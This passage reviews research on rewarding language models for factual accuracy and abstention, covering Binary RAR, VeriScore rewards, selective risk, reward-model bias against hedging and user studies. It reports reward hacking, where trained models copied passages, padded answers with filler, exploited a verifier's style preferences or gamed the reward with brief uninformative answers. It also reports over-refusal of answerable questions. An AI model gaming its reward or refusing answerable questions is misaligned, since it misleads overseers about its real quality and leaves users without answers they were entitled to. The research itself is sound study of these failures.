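The reward rose in every run while the answers got worse. With plain GRPO, the model answered with short extracts from the passages. With the KL penalty, copying stayed at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. With the copying penalty, the model refused most questions.

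Part of the problem is that GRPO gives each whole answer a single reward. Among the sentences whose probability changed, it raised the probability of 75.5% of the model's own well-supported sentences, but also of 72.0% of the copied ones. Pham and colleagues therefore give each sentence its own reward and advantage. A sentence is rewarded only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, the passages support it and it adds information beyond the question. Across four models and five datasets, this cut the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. Two language models that compared whole answers rated these about equal to the untrained models' answers and above those from every other training method tested.

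## One verdict for the whole response

Pham and colleagues reward each sentence separately. Chen and colleagues instead give the whole response one binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), which is 1 if a verifier finds nothing in the response that conflicts with retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. A page of correct facts with one wrong date therefore gets the same reward as a page of made-up claims.

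### From stored web pages to a verdict

The procedure has three steps:

1. Before training, the researchers took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and kept those that call for checkable facts. They searched Google for each prompt and stored up to ten web pages, discarding prompts with fewer than three reliable documents.
2. During training, the policy writes eight responses to each prompt. For each response, a keyword-matching method called BM25 picks eight passages of about 512 tokens from the stored pages.
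3. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reads the passages, the prompt and the response, and returns 1 or 0.

The reward uses no claim extractor and needs one web search per prompt instead of one per claim, so it takes far fewer resources to compute than VeriScore.

The verifier's instructions also set a lower standard than VeriScore. A response can include information that the documents lack and still score 1, as long as nothing in it conflicts with them. The paragraph about Ines Varga in the previous section would score 0, because a newspaper contradicts its opening date and a list of winners contradicts its medal count. If the model corrected those two claims, the paragraph would score 1 even if it were wrong about where Varga studied, because no document mentions that.

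A false claim can pass if the documents do not cover its subject, as with Varga's education, if BM25 does not pick the passage that contradicts it, or if the documents repeat the error, as some web pages do with the myth about the Great Wall. The stored pages come from a search on the prompt, so they are also unlikely to contradict false claims that a response makes about other subjects.

### Why the reward permits constant abstention

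On a short question, "I don't know" earns a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer, so only the KL anchor pushes the model to keep answering.

The first section gave the best policy under an anchored reward, in which each response has a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r/\beta}$. With a binary reward, every passing response is multiplied by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$. If the starting model passes with probability $q$, the best policy passes with probability

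$$\frac{q\,e^{1/\beta}}{q\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-q)}$$

and the passing responses keep their odds relative to one another. The table applies this to a question that the starting model answers correctly 30% of the time.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| Best policy at $\beta = 1$ | 51% | 41% | 8% |
| Best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ or below | 86% | under 0.01% | 14% |

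Each row has six correct answers for every abstention. Chen and colleagues base their theoretical case for the method on this property, because it means training should remove responses with errors without damaging unrelated skills.

A real model will abstain more than this, because the calculation treats each question separately and lets the policy take probability away from only the wrong answers. The policy can do that on a training question, where the reward reveals which answers are wrong, but on a new question the model may have several candidate answers and no way to tell which is right.

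Suppose the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones at all, and can only choose how often to answer. An answer is then right with probability 0.30/0.95, or about 32%, while an abstention always passes. At $\beta = 0.001$, the best policy multiplies the odds of answering by about $e^{-684}$, so it always abstains. The same starting split therefore leads to 14% or 100% abstention, depending on how well the model can separate right answers from wrong ones.

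GRPO's updates have the same imbalance. In a group with two correct answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, the correct answers and the abstention all have an advantage of +1.29. In a group with seven correct answers and one abstention, every response gets a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero. A ternary reward would make the abstention in that group less likely. Binary RAR therefore reinforces abstention on hard questions but never discourages it on easy ones. It also has no error penalty $L$ to adjust, so a developer who wants a higher answer rate has to strengthen the anchor or change the training prompts.

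### Long answers are more likely to fail

If errors are independent and the verifier catches all of them, the chance that a response with several claims passes is the product of each claim's chance of passing. The last column shows how often all eight responses to a prompt would fail, leaving GRPO with no signal.

| Claims, each 95% reliable | Chance of passing | All eight responses fail |
|---|---|---|
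| 5 | 77% | almost never |
| 20 | 36% | 3% |
| 50 | 8% | 53% |

Factual precision would average 95% at every length, so it would not favour any of these responses. Under Binary RAR, adding a claim cannot raise the chance of passing, and any doubt about the claim lowers that chance. This removes the reason to pad an answer with true but irrelevant statements, but it also gives the model a reason to leave out relevant ones.

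The anchor limits the loss of detail. If the starting model writes 5-claim and 20-claim responses equally often, the theoretical optimum keeps the error-free responses of both lengths, and 32% of its responses still have 20 claims. But this again assumes that the model can distinguish error-free long responses from those with errors. If it can control only the length, a weak anchor leaves only short responses.

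The pressure is weaker than these figures suggest, because a response fails only when a passage contradicts one of its claims. If half of the false claims had no passage contradicting them, a 20-claim response would pass 60% of the time. The reward is therefore strictest on well-documented subjects and most lenient on obscure ones, where models make more mistakes.

In Chen and colleagues' ablation, the model trained with $\beta$ at 0.001 collected the reward by writing brief, uninformative responses, which contradicts the claim in their summary for lay readers that models can't cheat this reward with vaguer or shorter answers. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this behavior. The theoretical optimum is practically the same at both values, so the stronger anchor presumably helps by slowing the drift toward such responses enough that training ends first. The safe value may then depend on the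 model and the length of the run.

### What Binary RAR did to Qwen3

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two reasoning models that had already been fully post-trained. Each Binary RAR run lasted about 2,000 steps. Other runs instead used VeriScore, a graded reward that depends on the share of claims the evidence supports. The researchers stopped those runs at 1,000 steps because further training damaged the models' general abilities.

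The first four result columns give hallucination rates in percent. For biographies and WildHallucinations, whose prompts are mostly about rare subjects, the rate is the share of claims that are unsupported. For GPQA and PopQA, which asks short questions about subjects of varying fame, it is the share of questions the model answers wrongly when it is allowed to abstain. The last column gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares responses to general instructions with those of a reference model.

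| Model | Training | Biographies | WildHallucinations | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 71.2 | 50.0 | 54.7 |
| | DPO | 66.9 | 39.8 | 65.2 | 49.1 | 53.0 |
| | VeriScore reward | 51.7 | 29.5 | 43.6 | 41.1 | 42.2 |
| | Binary RAR | 45.8 | 29.2 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 81.9 | 50.5 | 82.2 | 55.1 | 41.7 |
| | DPO | 73.4 | 43.9 | 82.6 | 54.5 | 39.6 |
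| | VeriScore reward | 61.1 | 32.6 | 73.0 | 51.3 | 38.4 |
| | Binary RAR | 46.5 | 28.9 | 46.6 | 37.3 | 43.0 |

The published 39.3% reduction in long-form hallucination is for the 8-billion-parameter model's average rate across biographies and WildHallucinations, which fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. The higher starting rate of 76.2% is for biographies alone. Supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring responses barely changed the average, and training on a general quality judge raised it to 65.4%.

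Binary RAR had the lowest hallucination rate in every column, but its lead over the VeriScore reward varied a lot. On long answers from the larger model, it led by only 3 points on average, after twice as many steps. The lead was much wider on short questions, but there the two rewards also treat abstention differently. Binary RAR gives "I don't know" full marks, whereas a score based on supported claims gives it almost nothing. The short-answer results are therefore mainly evidence that a reward should give credit for abstaining, which a graded reward could do too.

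The next table divides the larger model's short answers into correct, wrong and abstaining. Some of the figures are computed from the published rates.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 | 22.3 |
| PopQA, after | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 | 40.2 |
| GPQA, before | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 | 49.4 |
| GPQA, after | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 60.9 |

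On PopQA, the model gave up 2.4 correct answers per 100 questions and avoided 44.4 wrong ones, which is an improvement at any error penalty above about 0.05. On GPQA, the break-even penalty is about 0.21. When the model had to answer every question, it was slightly more accurate than before training, so it had not lost the knowledge.

At the theoretical optimum, correct answers should have become more common, but they became slightly rarer, and nearly all of the improvement came from abstaining. The model was selective about which questions it answered, but its signal was weak, and it was still wrong on 60% of the PopQA questions it answered.

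The biographies are stronger evidence of selection. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of supported claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. So the model dropped about 16 unsupported claims per biography and only 0.2 supported ones. If it had simply written less, it would have lost both kinds in proportion.

General quality also held up better under Binary RAR than under the VeriScore reward. On AlpacaEval, the larger model's win rate fell by about 1.5% in relative terms under Binary RAR and by about 23% under the VeriScore reward. The smaller model's win rate rose by 3% under Binary RAR and fell by 8% under the VeriScore reward. Average scores across ten benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and code stayed within 0.6 points of their starting values under Binary RAR, and fell by 2.0 and 1.2 points under the VeriScore reward. A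 language model judged the AlpacaEval responses, so the win rates do not establish that people would prefer them.

### Three variations on the reward

Two properties distinguish Binary RAR from the VeriScore reward. It judges the response as a whole, and its verdict has only two values. To find out which matters, the researchers tried three intermediate versions on their test of hallucination against usefulness, and all did worse:

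| Reward | What changed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Binary VeriScore | 1 if at least half of the claims have support | Still sensitive to style, with lower usefulness |
| Conflict-only VeriScore | Share of claims that nothing contradicts | The model added true but less relevant statements |
| Rating-based RAR | The whole-response verifier gives 0 to 10 | The model exploited the verifier's preference for certain styles |

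The first variant is a poor test of the all-or-nothing principle, since a biography in which half the claims are false can still pass. Conflict-only VeriScore is more informative because it shares Binary RAR's lenient standard of evidence, but adding true filler reduces the penalty for an error, and the model learned to add it. The rating version is the closest comparison for the two-valued scale because it keeps the same verifier, documents and unit of judgement. However, its ratings mostly measure how confident the verifier is that an error exists, so they do not reward a response for getting a larger share of its claims right.

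### Calibration-aware generation

Besides the VeriScore baselines described in the previous section, Luo and colleagues trained models with Binary RAR. In May 2026 they compared both rewards with their own method, calibration-aware generation, which does not change how the model searches for facts in its reasoning but controls which of those facts reach the answer.

To build training examples, the researchers had each model reason about a question and answer it. VeriScore then checked every sentence of the reasoning. A sentence got the label "reliable" if the share of its claims that had support reached a threshold, and "unreliable" if not. Sentences without checkable claims got a third label. GPT-5 rewrote the answer using only facts from reliable sentences and adding nothing new. The researchers fine-tuned each model to produce the labelled reasoning and then the revised answer. In use,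 the model writes its own labels and needs no search engine.

They justify this cut-off with the $L/(1+L)$ rule from the first section. Thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5 worked best, which correspond to error penalties of about 0.7 to 1.

In a check of 1,000 answers, rewriting raised the VeriScore from 67.8 to 79.8, and GPT-5 classified 96% of the rewritten answers as fully supported by the original reasoning and answer. The rewritten answers and the labels both improved training. On biographies, the full method raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 48.2 to 61.1. The score reached 55.7 with the rewritten answers but no labels, and 50.9 with labels but the original answers.

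The next table gives averages over five long-form benchmarks. Each cell lists precision, recall (supported claims relative to a target number), and the score that combines them, in that order.

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR | Calibration-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4 / 63.2 / 55.8 | 54.4 / 73.5 / 59.5 | 54.6 / 74.8 / 60.1 | 65.3 / 69.2 / 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 / 75.0 / 60.6 | 55.5 / 73.4 / 59.9 | 54.9 / 73.2 / 59.7 | 64.1 / 68.7 / 63.2 |
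| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 / 67.7 / 61.5 | 63.0 / 80.6 / 68.0 | 62.6 / 81.0 / 68.1 | 70.4 / 79.0 / 71.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 / 79.4 / 65.6 | 60.3 / 78.0 / 65.2 | 62.7 / 76.2 / 65.8 | 70.8 / 73.1 / 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 / 79.9 / 67.5 | 64.9 / 81.1 / 69.2 | 63.8 / 80.7 / 68.5 | 72.5 / 78.8 / 73.1 |

Binary RAR's lead over the VeriScore reward does not hold here. Its combined score is higher on three models and lower on two, and no difference exceeds 0.7 points. Its precision is higher on only two models.

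More worryingly for Binary RAR, the retraining also did not reproduce its main effect. In the original experiments, Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies rose from 23.8% to 54.2%. In the retrained version it went from 30.7% to 29.6%, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 26.3% to 23.2%. The two groups used different training prompts and somewhat different scoring, but scoring alone seems unlikely to hide an improvement of 30 points. An anchor that was too strong, a run that was too short, or a reward that works only on certain prompts would produce this result. Since neither reward changed the two smaller Qwen models much, the comparison is weak evidence about which reward is better when training succeeds.

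In the Llama models, recall rose by 10 to 13 points under both rewards, while precision stayed flat or fell slightly. This is also odd, because nothing in Binary RAR rewards extra claims. The recall gain seems more likely to come from something the training runs shared than from either reward. It may come from the preliminary fine-tuning that taught the models to reason.

Calibration-aware generation had the highest precision and combined score for every model, but it lowered recall for all three Qwen models, by as much as 6 points. Further training, in which a larger model guides a smaller one through the smaller one's own responses, recovered some of the lost recall and raised Qwen3-4B's combined score to 66.1. The evaluation somewhat favours the method, because VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the final scores, and GPT-5 both rewrote the training answers and ran the scoring.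 The VeriScore reward had a similar advantage because it was close to the test measure, but it gained much less.

### Graded or all-or-nothing

The best argument for graded rewards is that a model that starts out weak will rarely pass an all-or-nothing check. If each claim has only an 80% chance of being correct, a 20-claim response passes about 1% of the time, and all eight responses in a group fail 91% of the time. *SEVA* (2026), a paper on training models to verify claims, makes the general point that all-or-nothing rewards leave GRPO with almost no signal when an output has several required parts and most samples fail. Some signal remains if one response passes and seven fail, since the passing response gets an advantage of +2.65. But Binary RAR gives a model no reward for reducing its errors from 15 to 5, while precision would reward each correction.

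A graded score can also keep distinctions that the single verdict discards. *FARCA* (2026) turns a verifier's support score $h$, between 0 and 1, into $2h - 1$. A well-supported claim scores close to 1, a contradicted one close to −1, and an undecided one about 0. Binary RAR treats the supported claim and the undecided one alike.

One argument against graded rewards is that training can greatly amplify small differences in score. If two good responses score 0.95 and 0.90, then at $\beta = 0.001$ the theoretical optimum multiplies the odds of the first over the second by $e^{50}$. Training will amplify the difference even though it may come from a badly extracted claim or a plainer style. Binary RAR gives both responses 1 if neither contains a contradiction, so it doesn't favor either one. This is a good explanation of why the VeriScore reward did more damage on AlpacaEval.

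Verifier mistakes affect both designs. If the verifier wrongly flagged a contradiction in 1% of true claims, 18% of flawless 20-claim responses would earn 0, while the average precision of such responses would drop by only 0.01. However, a contradiction requires positive evidence, whereas Amatya and colleagues found in their audit that VeriScore's "unsupported" labels were often wrong.

A drop in accuracy after training can also come from a stage that doesn't use the reward. When Amatya and colleagues retrained Llama with the graded reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 41.6% to 23.1%. The loss came from the earlier supervised stage, which changed the format of the answers. The reinforcement learning stage changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. Amatya and colleagues did not test Binary RAR, so there is still no independent replication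 of its gains.

All-or-nothing scoring makes the most sense for answers of moderate length from a model that already produces some error-free responses, with an anchor strong enough to preserve detail. For a weak model or a very long report, rewarding each claim or sentence provides more training signal, provided that claims must also be relevant. A developer could start with the graded reward and switch to the single verdict once enough responses are error-free, though none of these experiments tested that.

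## Factuality against helpfulness and answer rate

A model trained with any of these rewards can make fewer errors by answering less, which gives users fewer true statements as well as fewer false ones. Developers therefore have to measure errors and answers together to judge whether training has done more than make the model cautious.

### The curve of errors against answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives each answer a confidence score. A developer could release only the most confident answer, then the top two, and so on up to all 100, each time noting the share of released answers that are wrong. Terven and colleagues call this share selective risk. At the right-hand end of a plot of selective risk against answer rate, the model answers everything, and the risk is its ordinary error rate. If the confidence scores are informative, the curve falls towards the left because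 the least reliable answers are withheld first. If the scores are useless, the curve is roughly flat because withholding answers at random removes right and wrong ones in proportion.

A fall in the error rate can therefore mean that the model has moved left along its old curve, answering less often and losing right answers along with wrong ones. Raising the abstention reward, as Jha and colleagues did, can cause this. A fall can also mean that the whole curve has dropped, so that the model makes fewer errors at the same answer rate. That happens when the model gets better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, or when it learns more facts.

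The table gives invented results for two models that would each get 60 of 100 questions right if they answered them all. One abstains on its least confident answers and the other abstains at random.

| | Selective model | Random model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 15 |
| Wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Abstained | 40 | 75 |
| Wrong among answered | 17% | 40% |
| Correct answers withheld | 10 of 60 | 45 of 60 |

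Both models cut their errors from 40 to 10 per 100 questions. In doing so, the selective model lost 10 correct answers and the random model lost 45.

Under the rewards $(1-t, 0, -t)$, the average score equals the answer rate multiplied by $(1 - \text{risk} - t)$. A model's risk must be below $1-t$ for it to score higher than it would by always abstaining. At $t = 0.75$, the selective model scores about 0.05 per question and the random one about −0.04.

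### Testing for over-abstention

A claim that training has reduced hallucination without merely adding caution needs several measurements:

- The risk of the original and trained models at the same answer rate. If the trained model answers half the questions, the fair comparison is with the original model's most confident half.
- The accuracy of both models when they have to answer everything, which reveals any change in what they know.
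- The share of questions that the original model answered correctly and the trained model declines.
- For long answers, the number of supported claims before and after training. The biographies from Chen and colleagues do well here, since they lost many unsupported claims and almost no supported ones.

A model with a low error rate on the questions it attempts can still refuse many answerable ones. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a HalluLens benchmark result in which Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted but wrongly refused 57% of the answerable ones.

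Forcing a model to answer is the most direct test of whether it knew the answers to questions it declined, but the score must be corrected for lucky guesses. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions sharply increased abstention, and that models answered most of the declined questions correctly once the option was removed. But random guessing would get about half of them right. A model that gets 70% right when forced may have known only 40% of the answers and guessed the rest, getting half of those right.

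*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) used 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about *Minecraft*. The unanswerable questions concern features that the game's wiki documented only after March 2025, so neither the retrieved pages nor, in most cases, the model's training data should contain the answer. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained correctly on 35.7% of the unanswerable questions. Trust-Align, a version fine-tuned for trustworthy answers, abstained correctly on 89.3% but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

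Thakur and colleagues conclude that abstention training moved this model and two others along the trade-off rather than beyond it, because all three ended up on or near the best combinations that other models achieved. Many of those other models are much larger, so the comparison doesn't show where each small model's trade-off curve lay before training. It does show that a model can reach an impressive abstention rate while losing most of its answers.

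### Training the model or filtering its answers

If a model already has a usable confidence score, a developer can leave the model alone and withhold answers below a threshold. In October 2026, Terven and colleagues compared this approach with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B, using short questions from TriviaQA. They tested three approaches:

- In reinforcement learning, the model learned to answer or abstain under a ternary reward, with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 stated in the prompts. There were four versions, each run three times on 504 questions.
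- The calibrated filter asks the unchanged model whether its own answer is true and compares its scores for "True" and "False". A two-parameter formula, fitted on 500 other questions, converts the difference into a probability.
- The learned selector is a copy of the model with a small set of added weights, trained on 8,000 answers labelled right or wrong and then calibrated in the same way.

The tests used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which was used in reinforcement learning, and the table averages the results over both. NQ-Open is a second set of factual questions that none of the approaches used for training.

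| | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong among answered | Score per 100 | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong among answered | Score per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, threshold in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.12 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.86 |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.91 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.25 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.42 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.08 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.25 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.20 |
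| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector lowers the error rate at a given answer rate. At a threshold of 0.65, the filter answered 40% of questions and the selector 41%, but 23.0% of the filter's answers were wrong, compared with 16.2% of the selector's. Fitting the filter's simple score to the same 8,000 labels brought no improvement, so the selector must have learned a better signal of correctness.

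The reinforcement-learning model answered more questions than the filter, with a slightly lower error share, but still scored lower. When the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, its answer rate fell by only 2 percentage points, while the selector's fell from about 41% to 21%. At 0.85, the filter released only two answers out of 2,000, but it avoided losing points. The trained model's weakness was therefore more its inability to adjust to the threshold than its trade-off between answer rate and errors.

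This is limited evidence against reinforcement learning. Terven and colleagues had not planned to test the trained policy against the filter, the results varied a lot between runs, and 504 questions is a small training set. But the filter takes so little computing time that any study claiming a benefit from trained abstention ought to use it as a baseline. The three selector runs took under two hours in total, compared with almost 24 for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs.

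On NQ-Open, no approach beat always abstaining. The selector ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the filter did, but its probabilities were calibrated on TriviaQA and were too high for harder questions. Grading errors explain part of the shortfall. A review of 150 responses found 40 correct answers that exact matching had marked wrong, and correcting those grades raised the selector's score to −0.40, close to zero.

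### Whether reasoning training harms abstention

"My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" has no answer without the dog's weight. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention because they lack a detail like this, rest on a false premise, concern recent events, or have no known or objective answer. They built some of the questions by deleting everything but the final sentence of a mathematics or science problem. Their main measure is recall, the share of such questions on which the model abstains. Larger Llama models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

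The finding that reasoning fine-tuning cut abstention by 24% comes from comparing DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1 32B with the instruction-tuned models they started from. Both learned by imitating written-out reasoning, not from a reward. The evidence on rewards comes from Tülu 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Abstention mostly improved during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then fell after reinforcement learning on verifiable answers. This agrees with *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, in which Song, Shi and Zhao trained models on mathematics problems.

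Longer reasoning did not improve abstention either. As s1.1's reasoning allowance rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it solved more answerable problems, but its abstention stayed level on one dataset and fell on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The models' reasoning often included doubts, but their final answers were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models detect internally that a problem is unsolvable but do not report it.

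Later studies mostly agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared six pairs of models in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. The gap between how well models answered and how well they abstained was much larger for the reasoning versions than for the instruction-tuned versions. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), higher reasoning settings reduced abstention across the GPT-5.4 family on robot-planning tasks. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), turning on reasoning made only a small difference to Qwen models on medical questions.

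*DeclineCraft* provides the cleanest comparison because 13 of its models can run with or without reasoning on the same weights. Without retrieval, reasoning significantly lowered correct abstention in eight of them, by 14 points on average, and raised it in none. Many of the lost abstentions became denials. Asked about copper horse armor, which the game added in 2025, one model replied that no such item existed and so gave 0 armor points. Counting denials as abstentions changes the finding, but a denial is a false statement that could mislead anyone who doesn't know the item exists. With retrieved pages in the prompt, the effect of reasoning varied by model.

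A fall in abstention is not always harmful, since some abstentions are unwarranted. The study of true-or-false questions recommends extended reasoning to reduce them. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) measured both premature diagnoses and unwarranted abstentions by Gemini 2.5 Flash on psychiatric cases. Allowing 128 tokens of reasoning reduced premature diagnoses from 24.2% to 18.9%, but with 2,048 tokens the rate was back up to 23.2%. The model also withheld a diagnosis in about 71% of cases that contained enough information. If each percentage refers to its own type of case, the model abstained on roughly 77% of the cases with too little information and 71% of those with enough, which is not far from abstaining at random.

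The damage seems to depend on what the reward encourages. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models had usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning anyway. They trained four models with a GRPO reward that also penalizes reasoning past the point where the model has decided whether information is missing. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average, reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models still answered well. The training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so the gain could be smaller on other kinds of questions.

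### Rewards learned from preferences

Developers also train models on human preferences. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses, then scores new responses during reinforcement learning. If those scores favour confident wording, they counteract any separate reward for admitting uncertainty.

Early evidence came from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), in which a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatically certain ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The human choices in the preference data showed a similar pattern. Raters disfavoured hedges, but they did not favour certainty as such, since they chose plain text slightly more often than emphatic text. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) added numerical confidence scores to responses and found that reward models favoured high confidence whether or not the response was good.

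The bias has persisted in newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the top-ranked model on a leading benchmark. A good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, then a direct wrong one. All five scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy at picking it by 22.6% on average.

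Reward models' preference for detail has been less stable. Fein and colleagues expanded correct solutions to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to 480. An older reward model scored the long versions higher, but several newer ones penalized length so heavily that they sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. The developers of the newer models had curated the training data to remove the bias toward long answers, and in doing so introduced a bias against them.

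To correct the bias against hedging, Fein and colleagues compared the reward model's internal activations for hedged and direct versions of the same answers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$, scaled to length 1. Before the reward model scores a response with activation $\mathbf{h}$, they remove the component along that direction:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

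After the correction, each reward model favoured direct wording on questions where it could identify the right answer and hedged wording where it could not. This is what a developer would want, and the correction needs no retraining. However, a hedged answer still contains an answer, so these tests provide little evidence about how reward models score a bare "I don't know".

Preference training can also make a model decline too many questions. Pan and colleagues trained Llama with DPO on pairs that ranked "I don't know" above wrong answers to questions the model could not answer. On a small set of known and unknown facts, the trained model's accuracy was 69.6%, compared with more than 87% for the other methods, because it declined questions it could have answered.

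### How users respond

Nahar and colleagues compared true answers, false answers and refusals by showing 599 people 18 questions each, with prewritten AI responses. One group saw nine true and nine false answers. In the other groups, two or four of the responses were refusals, and half of those groups also saw a reason for the refusals, such as conflicting information.

Participants were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, then refusals. They noticed the difference in accuracy, rating false answers about 0.8 points lower than true ones on a five-point scale. They gave unexplained refusals a satisfaction score of only about 1.2 out of 5. Explaining the refusals raised that score to 1.9 when there were two, but made no clear difference when there were four. When a system refused some questions, participants rated its other answers no more accurate than those of a system that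 never refused.

A reward built from such ratings would never favour abstention. If "I don't know" earns less than a wrong answer, the confidence threshold for answering under a ternary reward is below zero, so guessing is best at any probability of being right. But satisfaction is an incomplete measure of what helps people. Participants lost nothing by believing a false answer, and the researchers rotated the refusals across questions regardless of difficulty.

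Hedged answers are a compromise, but how well they work depends on the language and how they are displayed. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked bilingual people whether they would rely on an AI's answer to a hard geography question or look it up. People relied less on hedged answers, but they disregarded hedges more often in Japanese than in English. GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese, so the two differences tend to cancel out. A reward that produces suitable hedges in English may therefore need adjusting for other languages.

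Hedges should also prompt people to check doubtful answers, but some ways of displaying uncertainty have the opposite effect. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that people agreed with the AI more often when uncertainty was marked on individual tokens. When it was marked on the relations within an answer, they followed fewer links and did fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the markings instead.

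### When caution is worth the lost answers

The argument for caution is that users who believe a false answer have no reason to look elsewhere, as they could if the model had said "I don't know." The argument against it is that every abstention leaves users with work they had hoped to avoid by asking, and much of that work is unnecessary if the model would have been right.

A simple calculation shows what divides the two positions. Let $k$ be the cost of finding the answer elsewhere, and let $D$ be how much worse off a wrong answer leaves the user than a right one. If the model answers with a probability $p$ of being right, the expected loss is $(1-p)D$. If it abstains, the loss is $k$, assuming the user then finds the right answer. Answering is better when

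$$1 - p < \frac{k}{D}$$

For a pub quiz, if a search takes two minutes and a mistake is as bad as losing ten, a 20% chance of error is acceptable. Checking the label for a drug dose also takes two minutes, but if a mistake is a thousand times worse than in the quiz, the acceptable chance of error falls to 0.02%. When the user has nowhere else to look, $k$ is the whole value of a right answer, and the rule becomes the familiar threshold $p > L/(1+L)$. The model can then justifiably answer a high-stakes question with less certainty than if the user could consult a doctor or a reference book.

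The two invented models show why it matters which questions a model declines. Compared with answering everything, each avoids 30 errors per 100 questions. The selective model leaves its users 40 searches, so its caution is worthwhile if a mistake is more than 1.3 times as bad as a search. The random model leaves them 75, which raises that threshold to 2.5. High stakes can justify losing many answers, but better selection would still avoid the same errors with fewer searches. In the psychiatric test, the Gemini model withheld a diagnosis in most cases where it had enough information and still made premature diagnoses in others, so it left clinicians with extra work and only partial protection against premature diagnoses.

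## How developers of released models weigh errors against abstentions

Most of the experiments above used open models and published rewards. Companies that sell chatbots publish their aims and some test results, but rarely the rewards they train with. Test results also depend on what a model knows, which tools it has and how long it reasons, so they are only indirect evidence about the reward.

### Stated aims

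In its announcement of the hallucination preprint, OpenAI ranks correct answers above abstentions and abstentions above errors. It calls abstaining part of humility, one of the company's core values. It also cites its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, which says it is better to express uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong.

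A developer's ranking of errors as worse than abstentions does not determine how large the error penalty should be. If a correct answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0, any positive penalty $L$ is consistent with the ranking. At $L = 0.01$, a model should answer whenever it has more than about a 1% chance of being right, while at $L = 99$ it should answer only when that chance exceeds 99%. The ranking also has no separate category for requests for clarification, which a three-way grader would probably count as abstentions.

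OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates root-level rules from defaults, some of which users or developers can override. A confidence threshold for answering would fit best among the defaults, because a quiz and a pharmacy need different thresholds.

Product announcements are even vaguer. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an update as making the model "more reliable with facts", which could refer to better knowledge, more web searches or more frequent abstention.

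Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on documents that agree with its constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* says that training also uses example conversations and varied environments. That work aims to prevent harmful behaviour by AI agents rather than to teach models when to answer factual questions.

### What developers disclose about training

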